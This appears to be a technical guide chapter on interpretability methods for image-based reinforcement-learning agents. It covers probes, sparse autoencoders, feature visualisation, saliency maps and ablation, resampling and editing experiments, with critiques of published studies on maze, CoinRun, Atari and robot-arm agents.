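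Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, used probes on a maze agent with a modified IMPALA network. Instead of a convolution followed by a ReLU, it multiplies the outputs of two convolutions, which makes it easier to trace an output back to the weights. They collected 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8,14) and 2,000 without cheese, and trained a probe on each layer to tell them apart:

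| Recording point | F1 score |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 99.88% |
| Output of the six residual blocks | 99.88% to 100% |
| Convolutions inside those blocks | 0% to 69.07% |
| Action outputs | 81.20% |
| Value output | 2.73% |

The contrast between a block's output and the convolution inside it comes from the residual connection, which lets information about the cheese pass through even if the convolution adds none. The scores inside the blocks are also weaker than they look, because a probe that always predicts "cheese" gets an F1 score of 66.7% when half the mazes have cheese.

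The 99.88% score is very weak evidence of what the first layer has learned, because a yellow patch at a fixed position is easy to detect from the raw pixels. Training the same probe on the input image and on an untrained network's activations would provide the missing baselines. Testing it on mazes with the cheese elsewhere would be harder, because the probe never had to distinguish cheese at (8,14) from cheese in another square.

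A successful probe can also show how widely the information is spread. Oozeer and colleagues arranged a probe's weights in a table with one row per channel and one column per position. They used singular value decomposition to split the table into components, each pairing a pattern across channels with a pattern across positions. The largest component explained 30% of the variance in the weights, and it took 16 to explain 90%. They traced the largest component back to the filters and found that one filter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded elsewhere, while another counteracted many of the unwanted responses. This is similar to subtracting channel B from channel A. But some of the spread may come from the probe, because training can divide its weights among channels that carry the same information.

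### Why readable information may be unused

Suppose the layer after channels A and B only adds them. A coin and a saw on the same background then give the same total, which is 3, 7 or 11 depending on the background. A probe on the two channels distinguishes the objects perfectly, but the agent loses the distinction in the next layer.

Something like this probably happens on a large scale in Norton's Pong agents with frozen random filters. Norton found that only 1 to 3 of the 64 units in the first trained layer were active in a version of Pong without sticky actions, compared with 55 to 64 in agents with trainable filters under matched conditions. A probe could probably read many facts about the screen from the 3,136 convolutional activations, but 1 to 3 active units can pass on only some of them.

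A probe may also succeed by reading something that only correlates with the fact in question. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict their Sokoban agent's value estimate from the averages of its channels, explaining 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance. They think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on, a number that almost determines the value.

The Heist agent provides another example. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* gives probe accuracies for the object that the agent needs next and for the direction of its next move:

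| Layer | Next object | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Third recorded convolution | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Second fully connected layer | 76.8% | 67.3% |

The study interprets this as goal selection followed by navigation. But the keys always come in the same order, so a probe can predict the next object from the keys still on the screen. The results fit an agent that selects a goal, but also one that only encodes which keys are left.

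A low score also needs careful interpretation. Several single channels in the first convolution identified a key with more than 90% accuracy, yet the probe on the whole layer did no better than chance. The two tests may have measured slightly different things, or the probe may have had too many inputs to learn from the available examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for combinations of channels without labels. It is a small network that turns a list of activations x into a longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them. Training minimises

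‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest features. The idea is that a network may store more features than it has channels, by giving each feature its own combination of channels. This works best if few of the features occur together.

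In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on convolutional layers of a network that classifies photographs. Each training example was the list of activations at one position, with ten positions per photograph. Positions with large activations were more likely to be chosen, because most of the others showed only background. The SAEs found detectors for curve orientations that no single channel covered. One channel responded to two very different curves, and the SAEs split it into a feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. A stronger sparsity penalty weakened the third feature and strengthened the other two.

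The gains have been smaller in game-playing agents. Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 activations at each square of the Sokoban board and found some readable features. But for the agent's actions, the features had F1 scores 5.9% lower than single channels did, which is understandable because this network's channels are so clear.

In the Heist agent, replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction kept performance at 99.6% of the original in one layer and 102% in another. Poor reconstruction therefore probably doesn't explain why there were no separate SAE features for the keys and the gem. An SAE represents a pattern and its strength as one feature with a higher or lower value, so objects that differ only in the strength of a pattern can share one feature.

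In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained SAEs on 24 agents that played Ms Pac-Man. The agents have convolutional layers, but the SAEs used the 512-unit layer just before the output, so their features have no positions and cannot be drawn as maps. Each SAE had 2,048 features, 50 of which could be active at once. Between 70% and 85% of the features never activated in a sample of 2,500 games.

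That leaves about 300 to 600 working features. With 50 active at once, the average feature is active on 8% to 16% of frames. DuPlessie considers features active on more than roughly 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, though many fell below that level. A smaller SAE with fewer features active at once would be a sensible next step, because Ms Pac-Man may not contain 2,048 things worth representing.

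### Examples from play

The simplest way to find out what a channel or combination of channels responds to is to collect frames that activate it. As with the Atari patch finder, these collections usually contain only the strongest responses. One of the CoinRun researchers later warned that an object can appear in most of these frames even if the feature gives it very little weight.

Suppose a feature's activation is 5.0 for a platform and 5.2 for a platform with a buzzsaw on it. If the sample contains enough platforms with buzzsaws, all the top examples will show a buzzsaw, and "buzzsaw detector" will seem like the obvious label. Something like this happened with the pattern labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Every dataset example included a buzzsaw, but during play the pattern often responded to platforms without one.

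Gorton avoided this by dividing the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and choosing examples at random from each. In the platform case, examples at 5.0 would reveal the mistake. Frames where the expected object is present but the activation is low are also worth checking, since they can contradict a label directly.

### Images made by activation maximisation

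Activation maximisation creates an image instead of searching for one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update to the input x as

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the size of each step. The method follows the slope uphill, so it may end at a local peak instead of the highest one.

For a first-layer filter, the slope for each pixel is the filter's weight on that pixel. Repeated steps make pixels with positive weights as bright as possible and pixels with negative weights as dark as possible, which produces a high-contrast picture of the filter. In a deeper layer, the slope depends on which earlier units are active, and many strange images can excite the same unit.

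The method can work for simple agents. Luo and colleagues created images that maximised the probability of each of the drone's actions. For the well-trained drone, the image for "left" had something blocking the left side of the view, and the images for the other two actions followed the same logic. The images for a barely trained drone looked like noise.

For CoinRun's third convolution, the method produced clouds of colour that often included extremes such as pure red or white. The researchers tried shifting the image by different amounts between steps, penalising strong first-layer activations, and maximising NMF patterns instead of single channels, but none of these made the pictures noticeably clearer. They also retrained the agent with added noise and, briefly, with images designed to fool it, again without noticeable improvement.

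Dataset examples for that same layer showed recognisable objects, so it had readable features despite the clouds. The clouds more likely arose because the agent relies on visual shortcuts, and activation maximisation searches all possible images, most of which look nothing like CoinRun.

### How reliable are the optimised images?

Even a clear optimised image may be a poor guide to how a network handles ordinary input. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on a standard photograph classifier in *Don't trust your eyes*. If an image optimised for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as real photographs of cats. They compared the activations in each layer on a scale where 1 means as similar as those for two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as those for photographs of different classes. The similarity was close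 to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in later layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also modified a network so that its optimised images showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. This matters mainly if someone has a reason to deceive an inspector, but their mathematical argument applies more widely. They proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee that one can tell even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, if a unit's highest activation is 10, knowing which image produces it does not reveal whether an ordinary coin gives 2 or 9. They recommend using optimised images to explore, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

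Experiments with people also favour real examples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw images that strongly activated a feature map and then chose which of two new images would do the same. They were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing optimised images, where guessing would give 50%. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants chose which of two altered versions of an image activated a unit more. Optimised images helped them substantially more than having no examples, but not substantially more than photographs.

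A newer method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), keeps the images closer to real ones. It starts with photographs that strongly activate a unit and optimises a new image until the distribution of its activations in earlier layers is similar to that of the photographs. It also gives more weight to activations that matter for the unit, so that grass behind a bird is less likely to appear in the image for a beak detector. People found the results easier to understand than those of older methods, although complicated spatial arrangements still caused trouble.

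This approach might suit CoinRun, because it would steer the search towards images that resemble the game. But if the real examples all show buzzsaws on platforms, the new image probably will too, even if the unit mainly responds to platforms.

### Choosing a method

When a researcher is looking for a particular object, a probe with a baseline is usually the quickest start. When the researcher has no specific question, NMF and examples from play are good first choices because they need no labels and their results are easy to compare with the game.

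| Question | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of place does an early layer distinguish? | Clustering of positions | Groups that only reflect different patches of the input |
| Which patterns across channels are common? | NMF on activations | Common patterns that have no effect on the output |
| Which patterns affect the value estimate? | NMF on attributions | Misleading signs when objects occur together |
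| Which parts of this frame support this action? | Grad-CAM | Channels whose effects cancel out across the screen |
| Does the layer contain a particular fact? | Linear probe | Facts that are just as easy to read from the pixels |
| Do mixed channels contain separate features? | Sparse autoencoder | Dead features, and objects that differ only in strength |
| What does a channel respond to during play? | Dataset examples at several activation levels | Objects that always appear together |
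| What pattern does a first-layer filter match? | Activation maximisation, or the weights themselves | Images unlike anything in the game |

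## Testing what the eye has found

Most of these methods end with a person looking at a picture and giving it a label. That person can overlook things the agent depends on, or see connections that disappear once someone measures them. To test a label, a researcher has to turn it into a prediction, then change something in the game or the network and see whether the prediction holds.

### Misleading pictures of robot-arm agents

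In one of the Jaco arm agents that Dai and colleagues trained, a first-layer filter looked dead because activation maximisation gave an almost black image for it. When they set its channel to zero, the agent's success rate fell from 81% to 72%. The 81% may come from a test with added noise, since such agents typically reached 90% of targets with noise and 99% under standard visuals. With 125 target positions, the drop amounts to about 11 targets, and part of it could be chance, but the almost black image was still not a good reason to dismiss the filter.

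Saliency maps caused a similar problem. Dai and colleagues made theirs by covering one small circle of the image at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed. One Jaco agent had no readings from its joints, so it had to locate its own arm from the image. The saliency around the arm was so faint that, at first glance, the map seemed to show none. Making the arm invisible cut the success rate of such agents from 65% to under 1%, although some of that drop may have come from how unfamiliar the scene looked without an arm.

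The maps were also a poor guide to how much harm a distracting object would do. The table shows what happened when a red cube appeared beside the red target:

| Agents | Saliency on the cube | Success without cube | Success with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, randomised visuals, joint readings | Visible | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fetch, randomised visuals, no joint readings | None visible | 98.3% | 91.3% |
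| Jaco, standard visuals, joint readings | Very little | 99.5% | 25.8% |
| Jaco, standard visuals, no joint readings | A lot | 99.5% | 27.4% |

Among the Fetch agents, the cube hurt performance more in those whose maps showed no response to it. The two kinds of Jaco agent did about equally badly, though their maps looked very different. The maps come from the best of five training runs, but the success rates are averages over all five, so the mismatch between maps and performance could be smaller within a single agent.

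The method of covering the image also mattered. Dai and colleagues first blurred each circle, but some agents seemed to mistake the blurred patch for the target, so their maps partly showed a reaction to the blur. Filling each circle with the matching part of an average frame gave cleaner maps.

### Claims about Atari agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

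Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would rule out that mistake. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims, in which each part can be shown false separately: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

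They tested three of their own claims using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them change the game state directly. This is better than painting over pixels because the game draws a complete and consistent picture of the new situation.

A saliency map of a Breakout agent was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to support the claim that the agent had learned to aim the ball there. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency at the tunnel became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which is evidence against a general tunnel detector. The result is weaker evidence about aiming, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the ball went.

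In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent collected less reward, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but it gave almost no indication of which changes would reduce the agent's reward or by how much.

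Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support another of the researchers' impressions from the videos, that enemies were more salient when close to the player. At most two of the five enemies showed even a weak correlation in the expected direction, and when the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

Looking at pictures can still be productive. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) used saliency maps to find two programming errors in an agent that was already scoring well. The network had separate branches for the value of a situation and the advantage of each action, and the saliency map for the value branch was strong but chaotic. This suggested where to look, and checking the code confirmed that the errors were in that branch.

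### The order of the tests

Researchers should write down the label and its prediction before testing. The prediction should be specific enough to turn out false, such as "the highest activation in channel 55 is within one cell of the cheese, wherever the cheese is", whereas "channel 55 represents the cheese" is too vague. A claim that the agent uses the channel needs its own prediction, such as "replacing this channel's activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere will change the mouse's move at a fork". It also helps to note what result would count against the label and what size of effect would be too small to matter.

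The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh frames | The label describes the channel's activity beyond the frames that suggested it | Whether the agent uses the channel, and whether something else always appears with the object |
| Untrained network | The pattern comes from training and not just from the network's design | Whether the pattern matters for behaviour |
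| Ablation | The agent's output depends on the channel | What information the channel carries |
| Resampling | The output depends on a particular fact that differs between the two inputs | Whether other channels carry the same fact |
| Editing | Changing the channel is enough to change behaviour in the predicted way | Whether the same thing happens in ordinary play |
| Equally many random channels | The effect is specific to the chosen channels | Whether a different choice would have had a larger effect |

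The last row is a control for the three interventions above it, so it should accompany each of them.

The first test must use frames that played no part in finding the label. They should include scenes without the object and scenes with similar-looking things. If the label holds in all 60 of 60 independent frames, its failure rate is probably below 5%, because a label that failed 5% of the time would pass all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If the test relies on visual judgement, at least two people should judge the frames separately, given how much the raters of CoinRun features disagreed.

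### Comparison with an untrained network

A network with random weights can produce recognisable pictures of the screen and convincing difference maps. Adding cheese to a maze changes only the feature-map cells near the cheese, usually most strongly at its location, so even an untrained network can show a bright spot there.

Mini and colleagues picked out 11 of 128 channels by eye while moving the cheese. To test whether training produced these channels, the same person could count such channels in the trained network and in untrained copies, without knowing which was which. If they found 10 in an untrained copy, the 11 would mean little, but if they found none, the 11 would probably be a product of training. The test needs more than one untrained copy because random weights differ from copy to copy.

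Probes need this control as well. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) used linear classifiers to read facts about the game from several kinds of network, and found that an untrained convolutional network was a strong baseline. This is consistent with how well Norton's Pong agents played with random filters.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) made the same comparison a standard test for saliency methods. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer backwards. If the saliency map hardly changes, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

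Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the cumulative version to deep Q-networks for four Atari games, with 1,000 states per game. They tested five methods that cover or distort parts of the image, and most produced maps that clearly depended on the learned weights. The main exception was a popular method that blurs small circles. Randomizing the output layer, which affects the agent's choice most directly, changed this method's maps little.

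To find out why, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black made little difference. The cause was the formula, which added up the changes in the outputs for all the actions:

saliency = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original image, I′ is the blurred one, and π gives the network's outputs. Measuring only the output for the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The original formula probably depends less on that layer because a blur that strongly changes the last hidden layer will change the outputs under almost any output weights. The formula may therefore be better at showing what the hidden layers respond to than why the agent chose an action.

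For a feature map, the randomisation has to include the recorded layer and the layers before it. Randomising only later layers cannot change the map, because those layers play no part in producing it.

The choice of images also affects the comparison, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. It used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. Two methods then gave maps that highlighted the relevant object in a trained network and looked clearly different in a random one. In a game, a frame with only a ball on a black background is a poor test, because the ball is the only thing any network could respond to. If the frame also contains a paddle and bricks, the trained network's map can differ from the random network's.

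Rosynski and colleagues dispute the claim that guided backpropagation, a popular saliency method, works mainly as an edge detector and does not show what a network has learned. They judged its maps of Breakout and Seaquest agents by eye and found that better-trained agents had clearer maps. They also report that a variant of Grad-CAM gave readable maps after 250,000 training steps, long before the rewards showed any learning. But they list no experiment on a network with random weights, which might have produced similar maps, so the early maps are not good evidence that the agent was learning.

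### Zero or mean ablation

Setting a channel to zero can mislead, because zero may be a value the channel never has. Suppose a later unit computes

ReLU(2c + d − 5)

where c comes from a channel that is always 3, and d varies from 0 to 4 depending on what is on the screen. The unit's output normally ranges from 1 to 5. Setting c to zero makes the output zero whatever d is, so the agent may fail completely. It would be easy to conclude that c carries vital information, but it carries none, since it never changes. The later unit just relies on it as a constant.

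Mean ablation replaces each activation with its average over many frames. In this example c stays at 3 and nothing changes, which correctly shows that the channel carries no information. Dai and colleagues chose the average for this reason when they tested whether their agents needed memory. For Jaco agents with joint readings, holding the memory at its average cut the success rate from 99.1% to 74.6% if they had trained with randomised visuals, but only from 99.5% to 94.3% if they had not. When testing single convolutional channels, they replaced the activations with zero instead.

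The mean can also be unrealistic. If a channel is at 6 in one cell and zero in the rest, and the bright cell moves around a 16×16 map, the average is about 0.02 in every cell. The network never receives such a uniform map in play, but a blank map is normal for this channel. Zero is therefore often a reasonable choice after a ReLU. The mean is usually safer for a residual sum, which has no natural resting value of zero.

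The average can be taken once over the whole channel or separately for each cell. Separate averages preserve anything that is always in the same place, such as a response to the edge of the screen. A single average removes that too. If the two versions give different results, the agent may be using the fixed pattern rather than the moving object.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

Removing one channel at a time barely affected the Fetch agents. Those channels may still have mattered, because several channels can do the same job. Suppose an agent jumps when the sum of channels A and B is above 1, and both are at 2 near a saw. Removing either one leaves a total of 2, so the agent still jumps. Removing both brings the total to 0, so it doesn't jump.

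Testing every combination of channels quickly becomes impractical. A layer of 128 channels has 8,128 pairs and more than 10¹⁵ sets of 11. A researcher has to use the maps to choose which channels to remove together, as in the Sokoban work, where ablating the path channels as a group did far more damage than ablating the rest.

The measure of success may also be too coarse. Most agents reached nearly every target in the easy Fetch task, so an ablation could make the arm pause or take a longer route without lowering the score. Action probabilities and value estimates can reveal smaller effects. Dai and colleagues found that results varied more on the harder Jaco task, especially in the first layer, where a few channels mattered much more than the others.

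Ablations sometimes improved performance in these experiments, but only when the agent was performing below its best, for example on noisy images it had not trained on. Removing a channel that responds badly to noise can help. A higher score after ablation is therefore also a sign that the channel affects behaviour.

### Resampling the cheese channels

Resampling avoids made-up values and can test a specific hypothesis. If the 11 cheese channels affect the mouse only by encoding the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from another maze with cheese in the same place should leave the mouse's choices unchanged, while using activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often change them.

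Mini and colleagues checked in 200 mazes whether this changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The gap of 29 percentage points is good evidence that the position of the cheese in these channels affects the mouse. The 11% shows that the channels also carry other information that affects it, perhaps about nearby walls. The other 60% of cases are not necessarily failures, because a new cheese position often calls for the same move, and this agent ignores even real cheese in many mazes.

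That last point makes the prediction "the mouse will behave as if the cheese had moved" rather easy to satisfy. In the examples, when the copied activations came from a maze with the cheese near the top right corner, the mouse went to that location, but it ignored cheese that was far from the corner. A stricter test would also move the real cheese to the new position in the original maze and count how often the two changes lead to the same action.

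Mini and colleagues ran a second version with a control group of 11 randomly chosen channels from the rest of the layer. They measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

All the numbers are small, probably because most squares are in corridors with only one sensible way to go. Moving the cheese increased the effect of the cheese channels by 0.38 percentage points but slightly reduced the effect of the random ones, which supports the label. However, 70% of the cheese channels' effect occurred even when the cheese was in the same place, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese.

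They suggest that their search may have favoured channels that strongly influence the mouse in general. Random channels with similarly large activations would be a fairer control, and testing many random sets would show how much the result varies between sets. The procedure may also have weakened the effect. As the paper describes it, each channel seems to have received activations from its own maze, so in the random condition the 11 channels could have indicated 11 different positions.

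### Moving the cheese inside the network

Editing goes further than resampling because the researcher writes the new activations by hand. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited cell, even when this meant ignoring the real cheese, though the edit did not work for every location.

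To measure the effect, they calculated a score for each square of a maze. For a square t steps from the start, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right action at each step of the shortest path:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The root makes long and short paths comparable, but it also makes the scores look high. Suppose a path has 19 steps with a probability of 0.95 each and one fork where the correct turn has a probability of 0.05. The score is 0.82, although the mouse has less than a 2% chance of walking the whole path without a mistake.

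In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, raised the average to 0.695. This gain compounds over a path. If every step had the average probability, the chance of completing ten steps would double from 1.3% to 2.6%.

Some squares are easy to reach without any edit because they lie near the mouse's usual route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with those of the unedited network. The edits raised the average score at every distance from that route, so the mouse was not just going where it would have gone anyway.

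Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting cheese that their visual search missed. This is probably right, but the edits also imitated cheese only roughly, by raising one cell where real cheese produces a patch of activations with a particular shape in each channel. Copying all 11 channels from a run with real cheese on the target square would separate the two explanations. If the mouse still responded less than it does to real cheese, the rest of the effect would have to come from other channels.

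They also edited the whole layer at once. With the mouse at the start, they subtracted the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the layer's activations as the mouse moved around made moves towards the cheese much less likely at the decision squares of 100 mazes. With the mouse at the start, the subtraction must remove the cheese's influence, because it gives the layer exactly the activations it would have without cheese, and every later layer depends on this one alone. The result is informative because the same vector still worked after the mouse had moved. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector led to different behavior from hiding the cheese, so the cheese's effect on this layer must depend partly on where the mouse is.

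The vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This is further evidence that the layer represents the position of the cheese and not just its presence.

Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek cheese. A similar vector for the top right corner had the opposite asymmetry, attracting the mouse to the corner when added but having no effect when subtracted. Someone who had only added or only subtracted the vectors could easily have concluded that one of them was irrelevant.

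### Blinding the CoinRun agent to saws

The researchers who analysed the early-release CoinRun agent in 2020 edited its weights instead of its activations. They wanted the agent to stop responding to buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. Their starting point was the pattern across channels that NMF had found for buzzsaws in the third convolution. If v is that pattern, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

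removes it from any list of activations, where I is the identity matrix. They multiplied the weights of the next convolution by P at every position of its filters, so that layer could no longer respond to v.

Take the made-up patterns from the earlier NMF example, (2, 0, 1) for a coin and (0, 3, 1) for a saw, and suppose the goal is to remove the coin. The squared length of the coin pattern is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5:

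| Activations | Overlap with v | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Coin (2, 0, 1) | 5 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Saw (0, 3, 1) | 1 | (−0.4, 3, 0.8) |

The coin disappears. The saw changes slightly because the two patterns share the third channel. It also gains a negative value, which the next layer would never receive after a ReLU. In the real network, the buzzsaw pattern was almost entirely in one channel, so the edit was close to setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero and had little of this side effect.

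They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

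This is strong evidence for the label because the damage was specific. An edit that disrupted the network generally would have caused more failures of every kind. The second edit also led to more collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can turn around, so an agent that ignores one moving left may hit it after it has turned.

When the buzzsaws are made invisible, the agent has no visual information about them and fails more often. The edit produced about 39% of that increase in failures, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. Like the maze agent, this agent used the visible feature but did not rely on it alone.

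### When an edit leaves the normal range

An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs in play. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Mini and colleagues noted that their network had never trained with the changes they made, and they were surprised that it behaved so coherently.

Huber and colleagues found a clear example of how much the replacement value can matter. To check whether saliency maps picked out the right pixels, they started with a completely covered image, uncovered the most salient pixels first, and measured how quickly the network's original output returned. These are their results in the game Frostbite for maps made by covering patches with black. Higher is better:

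| Starting image | Saliency map | Random map |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 5.65 | 0.51 |
| Random pixels | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The same maps look excellent in the first test and worse than random maps in the second. They identified the pixels that matter when everything else is black, which are not necessarily the pixels that matter in general. A channel can likewise seem vital under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation.

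Resampling is safer because the network produced each copied map itself, but the combination of maps can still be abnormal. If 11 channels indicate cheese at the bottom right while the other 117 come from a maze with cheese at the top left, the later layers receive contradictory input that no real maze would produce. Changing the game itself avoids this problem but can alter more than intended. For example, Atrey and colleagues note that moving the player also changes other things that matter to the agent.

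When an edit is made by hand, it helps to try several sizes and compare them with the channel's usual values. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 after trying a range of values on one maze. Recording channel 55 at the cheese in a few hundred mazes would show how often it gets that high. If the mouse also changes course at values the channel often reaches, the edit probably acts through the same mechanism as real cheese. If the mouse changes course only at much higher values, the edit may exploit a weakness that has no role in ordinary play.
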